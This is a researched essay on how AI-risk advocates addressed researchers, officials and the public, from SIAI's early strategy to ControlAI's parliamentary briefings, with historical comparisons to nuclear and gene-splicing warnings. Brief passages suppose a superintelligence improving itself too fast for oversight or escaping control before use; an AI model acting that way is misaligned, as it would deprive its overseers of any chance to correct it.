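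The statement mentioned extinction only at the end of a list that included the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity. A friar could therefore sign because he thought machines should not replace people, and a computer scientist because he thought they might kill everyone. This made a broad coalition possible, but we can learn little from a signature about what the signer fears most, and members may disagree once a government offers them part of what they want. For example, a law that broke up the largest AI companies might satisfy many readers of the encyclical without stopping the race to superintelligence.

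### Where religious opposition fell

The early advocates expected religious opposition to hurt them because in 1999 they wanted to build the machine themselves. By 2026 companies were building it, and religious leaders directed most of their criticism at those companies. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in August Leo told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating "a new form of domination" and warned of "economic colonialism". Thiel is the prominent exception, and he has reportedly extended his argument against the people warning about AI to include the pope.

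Church leaders have not been outright hostile to the companies. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican when Leo presented the encyclical, and USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) says that church leaders and Silicon Valley executives have held private conversations for nearly a decade. The views described here are those of religious leaders. A pope's opinion reaches many Catholics, but many of them disagree with popes about other things.

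Religious opposition to uncontrolled AI helps advocates who now want laws, but their past remarks about religion may make it harder to use. They answered the comparison with religion partly by stressing how little they thought of religion. The 2010 checklist described belief in God as a "common whipping-boy" on LessWrong, and the member who defended the site replied that theism had been discussed and was wrong. Yudkowsky told Horgan that humanity should say "Oops" about religion and admit that it was "not even a little right". This approach may have reassured scientists who suspected a cult, but it is a poor way to win the support he now wants from religious congregations.

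## Whether to address researchers, officials or the general public

For most of their history, the advocates did not try to win over congregations or any other large part of the public. Yudkowsky planned to approach people in stages, with ordinary people last, and the Singularity Institute kept roughly to that order even after it had stopped trying to hasten the arrival of AI. It preferred to talk to researchers who might build AI and donors who might pay for safety work. Bill Hibbard told the institute at the time that this was a mistake. In the 2020s several groups, including MIRI, turned to officials and voters.

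### Why start with insiders

Researchers decide what to build, so persuading one can change what gets built, while a newly worried voter can do little until someone proposes a law. In a 2012 LessWrong post, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, SIAI said it wanted to talk with scientists who were both highly competent and close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of mental work), and to have introductory papers for them to read. Its three examples were the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the neuroscientist Henry Markram and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The institute was also studying people who had abandoned dangerous research, such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project, to learn what had changed their minds.

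One commenter thought the institute could do the most harm here, because experts notice when somebody uses advanced ideas without understanding them. Another preferred to appeal directly to the public, arguing that organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors. Someone else asked whether hostile public opinion would do much more than force the research underground or make researchers "more circumspect". Greater caution would have been welcome if it extended to their work as well as to what they said.

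SIAI expected little good from officials. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quotes SIAI's 2001 treatise as predicting that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". SIAI relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who it thought would be most likely to get Friendly AI right. This argument is weak because a researcher who is very good at making a machine powerful may still be bad at making it safe.

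Yudkowsky had also given up on correcting what the public believed about the future. In May 2006, a member of the SL4 mailing list asked him whether they should warn people about irresponsible predictions. In *Anti-singularity spam*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that popular futurism was broken "far beyond the point where I could repair it" unless he spent his whole life on it. He thought it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people predicting when one would arrive.

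Part of his explanation was the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In one experiment, a group of professional analysts estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would break off relations. Their estimate was higher than the one a second group gave for the break in relations alone. Adding vivid details to a forecast can therefore make it more convincing but less likely to be true, which is a hazard for anyone who wants newspaper coverage. Because the analysts were professional forecasters, the experiment gives no reason to think that experts are a safer audience.

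The fullest argument for keeping quiet was *Self-improving AGI*, posted in 2011 by a German LessWrong member with a background in psychology. The author accepted that open discussion did no harm while outsiders considered the subject science fiction. But the author warned that in a decade or more, once robots were common, people might take the idea seriously and react with violence, and foreign powers might refuse to let another country finish a self-improving AI. The author wanted an international project, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, that would pretend to be building an AI of roughly human ability. The author saw no point in asking for consent, because most of the world's people would never give it.

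A critic replied that secret programmers make more mistakes because fewer people check their code, and that cryptographers distrust unpublished systems for this reason. If three secret teams each found a different way to build a machine that only seemed friendly, none could warn the others. The critic also said that people who caught a project lying would stop believing its assurances, and that the essay would make its author a liability to any such project. The author agreed about mistakes and sharing, and added that a leak would make the public backlash "absolutely fatal".

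These replies seem decisive against lying, but they don't show that advocates must address the general public. Another participant suggested a middle course, in which voters choose representatives and advocates need to educate only a small group of politicians.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard's complaint that SIAI had contempt for democracy rested on his forecast of who would control AI. He expected individual researchers to have the important ideas, and wealthy organisations to buy, copy or seize them. The dangerous AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" that no researcher could afford. Corporations would design them to seek profit, and governments to seek political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force either to protect everybody else, by demanding regulation and an agency to enforce it.

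He was right about the computers, since companies now train the most capable systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. A researcher who objects to a project can resign but usually cannot stop it. Persuading researchers achieves much less if their employers make the decision.

Samantha Atkins, writing on SL4 in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), called his faith in the public "touching". She wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Voters can still decide whether to accept a danger that others want to impose on them, even if this is a reason not to let them design an AI. Similarly, people don't need to know how to design a nuclear reactor to have a say in whether one is built nearby.

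Ben Goertzel identified a more important disagreement about how quickly AI would advance. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself so fast that nobody outside the project has time to respond, and laws passed after the first alarming machine appears are useless. In a soft takeoff, the change takes years and governments can act. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) accepted the distinction and expected years or decades between the first truly intelligent machines and the Singularity. He doubted that anyone could hide such machines for long in a rich, open country with "lots of whistle blowers". Once machines began to surprise people, he thought, a public that had grown up with frightening films would demand action, and politicians would either regulate AI or try to prohibit it.

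Hibbard also answered the objection that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He argued that outlaws would have to hide large computers, skilled designers and their use of networks, while the government could put enormous resources into safe AI. He called the possibility that some countries would not regulate "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would learn to cooperate. Advocates of a worldwide halt still face that problem. Hibbard thought prohibition was impossible, and he considered it counterproductive to regulate research in 2003 because real intelligence was decades away. He therefore disagreed with SIAI mainly about preparing the public for a later decision.

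Hibbard (2006) raised the subject again before the Singularity Summit of May 2006. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, he complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines, and he proposed inviting James Hughes or the Dalai Lama. The organisers were not just avoiding opponents, since the speakers included Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who wanted to ban the new technologies. But the audience would hear only from enthusiasts and a prohibitionist, and nobody would explain what an ordinary safety law might do.

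### A pamphlet for everyone

In 2013 a LessWrong member asked why MIRI had never written something short and clear for people without mathematical training. *MIRI strategy* proposes making this the institute's top priority. Its author had come to take the danger seriously after about 20 minutes of conversation and had persuaded other intelligent people in less than an hour. The post suggests that MIRI could test drafts on a few readers, compare two versions, revise until the results stopped improving, and then ask every supporter to share the text.

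Luke Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that 1,000 pamphlets about wells in Africa might produce five useful supporters, but that producing five with pamphlets about self-improving AI would take 100,000, or 20,000 for each supporter. Yudkowsky's old estimate had been much more optimistic, although he counted people who finished an article and Muehlhauser counted pamphlets handed out. Muehlhauser also thought that direct appeals had attracted people who liked future technology, when MIRI needed people who could think well. MIRI was therefore giving copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story to leading universities and technology companies.

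As the proposer pointed out, one failed pamphlet is poor evidence about pamphlets in general. Muehlhauser was counting recruits for MIRI, not readers who might support a law.

Others in the discussion wanted MIRI to focus even more on experts. An AGI researcher wrote that people in the field were paying attention but remained unconvinced, so MIRI should publish a proper technical argument before any pamphlet. Another commenter wanted support from senior academics, because some young researchers were doing this work as a hobby while studying for doctorates on other topics, and that support would let them do it openly without ruining their careers.

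### What researchers did when they met

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had examined the subject in 2008 and 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz, appointed a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all established researchers and none from SIAI or Bostrom's institute. They met at Asilomar in California, which the organisers chose partly because biologists had discussed the risks of gene splicing there in 1975.

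The panel disappointed the advocates. Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control (*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The members who studied these fears suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, though they saw value in research on checking how complex systems behave.

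Horvitz later set up a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) includes loss of control among the study's topics and asks what research would make a dangerous superintelligence less likely. He also asks how public anxiety, which some considered premature or mistaken, might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". Leading researchers were now willing to discuss the danger, but some still considered public alarm a risk.

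The atmosphere had changed by January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. All three founders of DeepMind helped organise it, as did Horvitz and his co-chair on the AAAI panel, Bart Selman. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers barred reporters and let nobody share another person's remarks without permission, so that people would talk candidly. Yudkowsky, Legg and Vernor Vinge sat on a panel about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Hibbard also attended, as did at least five members of the 2009 panel.

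A few days later, the participants published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 early signatories, including the DeepMind founders, the president of AAAI and Yudkowsky. The letter mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and it did not call for anyone to stop or slow down, which made it easy for a company building AI to sign.

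On 15 January, soon after the conference, Elon Musk, who had spoken there, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The institute then invited applications for about $6 million of it, which GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* calls an important step for a new field. Open Philanthropy recommended adding $1,186,000. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), almost 300 teams applied and 37 received money. The $7 million was about thirteen times SIAI's whole budget for 2009, though it had to last three years.

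This is the best evidence for the insider strategy, since a donor said he was acting on the researchers' word. It is less clear that the advocates had changed the researchers' minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the conference, Selman recalls that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and seemed "too alarmist". He attributes the change since then to several events, above all that machines were beginning to see and hear. The researchers' worry seems to have come largely from their own results, though years of argument had given them something to read once they became worried.

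### Whether the warnings recruited builders

The gifted programmers and billionaires most able to act on a warning about AI were also the most able to build it. Unlike ordinary voters, they could start a laboratory after hearing that AI could transform the world. Critics within the movement say that its warnings helped to create the companies it now fears.

The founders' statements give this some support. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview for LessWrong. He and Demis Hassabis had met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

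Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. That May he emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI. Musk and OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, had both attended the Puerto Rico conference. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

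The reasoning in the email follows easily from the warnings. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future, and that nobody can prevent one, will want careful people to build it, and most people consider themselves careful. SIAI had reasoned the same way when it planned to build a friendly AI before anyone else could build a dangerous one.

Still, these statements show only what influenced the founders, not what would have happened without the warnings. Legg had worked on general AI since about 2000, in Goertzel's company, so he hardly needed Yudkowsky to interest him in it. Altman's 2023 remark was a casual post teasing a well-known critic of his company. Selman's slides list strong commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu "at a scale never seen before in our field". These companies didn't need a warning about extinction to see the value of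 software that recognises speech and pictures.

The warnings probably brought some talented people and early funding into the field sooner, but nobody can say by how many years. How much harm this did also depends on who would otherwise have led the field. Recruiting worried founders may have helped if the alternative was a company with no interest in safety, but it made matters worse if each new founder added a competitor and left less time for caution. OpenAI was a response to Google, and former OpenAI staff concerned about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, which suggests that the effect of this added competition was considerable.

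Telling officials about AI is also risky, because a minister may accept that AI will be enormously powerful but not that nobody will be able to control it, and may then decide that the country needs to have it first. Advocates can reduce this risk by speaking first to officials who already expect AI to be powerful, and explaining why owning it would not mean controlling it.

### What researchers leave unsaid

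Officials and reporters judge a technical danger largely by what experts tell them, so an expert's silence affects them too. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a LessWrong discussion of machine learning, includes one contributor's account of how colleagues reacted when someone brought up AGI safety over lunch. They found it distracting, and rude because it implied that their work might be harmful. It also lowered the speaker's status by marking them as one of "those LessWrong people". This is one person's account of one group, but it fits the 2013 concern about young researchers' careers.

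In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat poor discussion of extinction risk as itself a danger. They write that earlier false alarms, party politics and associations with science fiction can discourage people from discussing it seriously. They also cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. To detect the problem, they suggest watching whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly and whether the public and the experts agree.

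Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 researchers fear extinction from AI and 60 do not. If half of the unworried researchers are willing to talk to reporters but only one in eight of the worried ones is, reporters can interview 30 unworried researchers and five worried ones. They will conclude that about one expert in seven is worried, when the true figure is two in five. Worried researchers who read the coverage will think they are more isolated than they are, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

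The public can also hear too much alarm, if reporters look for the most frightening quotation or if calm researchers find the subject too silly to discuss. Anonymous surveys of whole groups of researchers are a better guide to their views than interviews with volunteers.

Insider meetings can also keep outsiders from learning how worried researchers are. The rules in Puerto Rico helped people speak freely to one another, but outsiders saw only a mild letter that almost anyone in the field could sign. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński describe a later version of this problem at AI companies. They argue that many employees who joined to make AI safer would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, and should say so publicly. Otherwise, an official who sees a worried researcher working at a company may reasonably assume that the researcher approves of what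 the company is doing.

### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, chose to address politicians directly and in large numbers. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a member of its staff, describes 140 introductory meetings with British lawmakers or their aides between September 2024 and February 2026. About 42 per cent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The team began with no contacts in Parliament.

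ControlAI asked each politician to support a short public statement that mentioned the risk of extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The earliest supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce colleagues, and politicians felt safer signing once they had seen people they trusted do so. More than 100 signed, although staff in Parliament had warned that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". García Martínez learned to say early in a meeting what a politician could do, after one interrupted to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

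*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster, after about three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who were not already supporters, 48.5 per cent signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so well over a third of the supporters probably signed without a meeting. This fits the claim that support was spreading by itself.

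They compare this with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year if its campaign began in December 2024, as they say. It was about 75 a year counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began. Both rates are fast, but Zero Hour asked lawmakers to back a specific bill, which commits them to more than a general statement does. The comparison counts signatures and gives little evidence of influence on policy.

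ControlAI has used the same method abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in total and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and credits this work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

In Britain, the supporters soon began to act. On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, MPs proposed giving ministers the power to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. By July, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading ControlAI's campaign among London politicians (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

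In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* cautions that bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's help. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for that help, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called the bill the wrong approach.

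Answering a question in the Lords later that month, a minister said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", which is the approach the government prefers (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is a sensible way to check a program that reads X-rays, but a superintelligence might escape control before anybody had sold or used it. By October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

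ControlAI has mostly reached politicians who are not ministers. The lgonza assessment found records of 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, so the figures don't prove that lobbying decided the policy. But a few staff can brief a hundred backbenchers and still not change what ministers hear every week.

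Voters could put more pressure on ministers, and ControlAI has begun to involve them. Its British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails by the spring of 2026, but lgonza credits the emails with only five to ten signatures. Most of them came late in the period, and García Martínez thinks they also made MPs more willing to meet. The British campaign has so far won its support mainly through private conversations with politicians, much as the early advocates hoped to win over researchers.

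## What earlier warnings about nuclear weapons, gene splicing and nanotechnology achieved

Physicists and biologists had to choose whether to warn officials, colleagues or the public decades before ControlAI briefed its first member of parliament. In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by its researcher Katja Grace, one on the physicist Leo Szilard and one on the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. People often cited both cases as proof that scientists can foresee a danger and act on it, and MIRI wanted to check whether that was true. A later quarrel over nanotechnology concerned the AI advocates more directly, because Yudkowsky had once wanted AI partly as a defence against nanotechnology.

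### Szilard before the war

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. In this reaction, a neutron causes an atom to release more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. He asked the British authorities to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard did this mainly to get their attention and money for research. The authorities accepted the patent but were not interested in the research.

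Officials had good reason to doubt Szilard in 1934. Nobody yet knew of a reaction that would work, and he planned to start his search with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". When physicists announced the discovery of fission in early 1939, Szilard had been thinking about the problem for five years and saw at once that this might be the reaction he needed. An official would have been right to believe him by then.

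Szilard then asked physicists not to publish on chain reactions. American, British and Danish physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused and published a paper reporting that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, one more than the figure physicists now accept. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, concludes that Joliot's paper led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. It also concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though that project was far behind for other reasons.

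In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference, although popular histories treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project. It led to a small committee, and by 1941 the American view was that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. That changed when British scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, that the United States could build one. MIRI also found no sign that the committee had caused the later acceleration. This famous warning may therefore have had little effect, and Szilard had wanted it to get his own side to investigate the weapon first.

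### Secret appeals in 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and some scientists in the project's Chicago laboratory no longer saw a reason to use the bomb. A committee of seven, including Szilard, wrote to the officials advising the Secretary of War. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described living with a vision of Pearl Harbor repeated a thousandfold in every major American city, but most of the report was careful argument. They wrote that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Controlling the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union was too large to have no uranium of its own. Having more bombs than an enemy would not prevent a surprise attack and might tempt the enemy to strike first.

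They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of the United Nations watching, and then to offer to give it up if other countries did the same. They also argued that if no such agreement was possible and an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay showing that the bomb worked, because other countries would then start later and with less certainty. The committee estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

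This good forecast did not change the decision. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the officials had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Five days after the Chicago committee reported, four senior physicists signed the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and said scientists had no special competence in political problems.

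Szilard next tried a moral appeal. He explained in a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), that a short petition had no room for the thorough analysis of the post-war world that arguments about expediency needed. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it. According to the museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the lists were used for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

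The Chicago scientists knew about the weapon and had some access to officials, but they had no authority over it. Secrecy also kept them from telling anyone who might have pressured the government. Wellerstein traces that secrecy back to Szilard's own 1939 campaign, which journals, civilian officials and finally the Army took over and extended. Those who began the secrecy had expected it to be temporary.

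### The campaign to frighten the public

The Franck committee was sure that once Americans knew what the bomb could do, public opinion "will support all attempts to make the use of such weapons impossible". It could not test this prediction at the time, but after Hiroshima the scientists were free to do so. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard had thought political action unlikely until bombs had been used and the public grasped their power.

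In early 1946 the newly formed Federation of American Scientists published a cheap paperback, *One World or None*, which sold more than 100,000 copies, according to PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. That May, Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. In November the committee announced a campaign to raise $1,000,000 to publicise six statements of fact (*Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein*, Princeton Alumni Weekly, 1946). Einstein (1947) told potential donors that "there is no secret and there is no defense", and that the bomb could be controlled only if the world's peoples were roused to understand it.

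The scientists and their allies used fear deliberately. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998), a collection of essays on how Americans have lived with nuclear weapons, quotes a magazine article that the chemist Harold Urey began with "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio programme described an atomic attack on Chicago, after which troops closed the city and let nobody return. *Reader's Digest* described a hypothetical radioactive mist over New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "Scare them a little" and incidentally to give them some science.

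The campaign asked for international control of atomic energy, similar to a plan by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal. An international authority would own or manage the uranium and the most dangerous plants. Some people who shared this goal disliked the campaign's method of frightening the public. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on the cooperation that atomic energy made possible. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that the louder the scientists shouted, the less anyone would hear them. Lilienthal said in 1947 that two years of horror stories had taught people nothing useful, because fear "can never be depended upon to produce good".

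The Emergency Committee received thousands of letters in its first year, some from people who had no money to give and offered their time, according to Oregon State University's *The Response*. The scientists also helped win a 1946 law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* counts this as a success for public organising, but Boyer thinks the law created only the appearance of civilian control.

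Attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control failed. The American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946 would have let the United States keep its bombs until the new system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and neither side gave way. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him.

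### Boyer's case against fear

Boyer argues that the scientists helped cause this result. They had taught the public that the bomb was terrifying, but not that diplomacy was the best protection from it. Frightened people then looked for safety in having more and bigger bombs than anyone else. His strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report and helped lead the campaign, and who wrote in January 1951 that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

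Suppose that without any campaign, 40 voters in 100 would be alarmed enough about the bomb to want their government to act, and that the scientists raise this to 70 with speeches that all end by calling for a treaty. While relations with the Soviet Union are good, half of the alarmed voters want a treaty and half want more bombs. Relations then worsen, and only one in five of the alarmed voters still wants a treaty. That leaves 14 voters who want a treaty and 56 who want more bombs, compared with 8 and 32 without the campaign. The campaign has added 6 supporters of a treaty and 24 supporters of an arms race.

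This is roughly what Boyer describes, and it could well have happened. But in the example, hostility between the two countries causes most of the damage, and the real hostility had causes other than the scientists. Wellerstein says that even military men commonly favoured international control just after the war, and gave it up when relations with Moscow went bad. Boyer acknowledges that Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria contributed to the scientists' decline. He does not show that Americans who had heard the scientists were keener on the hydrogen bomb than those who had not. Eberhart (1947) reported on a national study of public opinion about the bomb, but planning for the study began only in early 1946, after months of frightening articles and broadcasts, so it could not show what the public had thought before them.

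Boyer's own book describes a case in which fear worked. From 1954, scientists warned that American and Soviet bomb tests were scattering strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collected in cows' milk and children's teeth. Officials played down the danger, newspapers publicised it, and activists turned the alarm into pressure for a ban. Boyer says these fears played "a crucial role" in the treaty of 1963, which stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing above ground. Parents could worry about milk without imagining a war, and demanding more tests would not have protected them. The treaty also required much less of governments than giving up the bomb would have, and the two superpowers kept testing underground.

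### Fear on television in the 1980s

Fear of nuclear war rose again in President Reagan's first term, and with it a movement to freeze the number of weapons. Boyer heard one of its leading speakers, the paediatrician Helen Caldicott, mourn the children who would die. Her talk reminded him of the sermons on hell he had heard as a boy, which brought sinners forward in tears but also caused a good deal of cynicism. Boyer thinks Reagan undercut the freeze movement in March 1983 by proposing a shield against missiles, which offered frightened people another way to feel safe without having to trust the Soviet Union.

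That November the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the audience at over 80 million. On the evening of the broadcast, they telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film. One of the researchers, William Adams, found little change in public attitudes, although many people had expected a shift, according to a commentary from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987). Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and their results contradicted the impression the polls had given. Their survey covered different things, which a film can affect without changing anyone's opinion of the defence budget. These included how much nuclear war was on people's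 minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it.

The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig's *The Day After* (2023) connects the film with his later turn towards agreement with Moscow. But Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes more of the entry, in which Reagan concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, a conclusion that could support either an arms treaty or a new missile.

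### The biologists' pause

The scientists who warned about gene splicing were doing the experiments themselves. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to other DNA, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

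A year later a much easier method let almost any laboratory combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger, and the Academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and experiments that used DNA from cancer-causing viruses. It asked only for care with experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria.

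The letter calling for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments addressed fellow scientists in a sober tone, and they often called the risks speculative. But *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone observed the pause, including those who thought it unnecessary. No law required them to. The field was still small and the signers included many of its leading people, so anyone who ignored the pause would have had to explain why to them.

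The pause was to last until a meeting could decide what to do next. Scientists from around the world held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with some lawyers and many reporters present. The organisers kept germ warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore later thought the meeting had succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions, though the historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised it for doing so. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody, which by most accounts frightened the audience more than the risks from the bacteria had.

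The next day the meeting voted overwhelmingly to let the research continue with precautions that increased with the risk. For some work, scientists would use weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, and they would forgo a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, required its grantees to follow rules based on these recommendations. Companies followed the rules voluntarily, often more strictly than universities because they had more money for safety.

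Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the new method, compared the meeting to a witch hunt and said that people were afraid to disagree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later opposed any regulation. Other critics thought the scientists had given themselves too much say over a danger to everybody. Many of the scientists wanted above all to avoid regulation by outsiders. Grace also found that biologists tended to think other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

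Gene-splicing research turned out to be fairly safe. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and within twenty years good high schools were teaching such experiments. Berg believes scientists won public trust by raising the alarm themselves. But the organisms they feared did not appear, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have stopped them.

Grace gives an example of why this matters. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. That halves the harm if each escape causes a stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, it only delays this by about a month.

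### The Cambridge hearings

After Asilomar, gene splicing remained controversial among people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists opposed the plan and took their case to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with the university for years. He held public hearings in June and July, where he talked about monsters and Frankenstein, and leading scientists argued with one another before a crowd.

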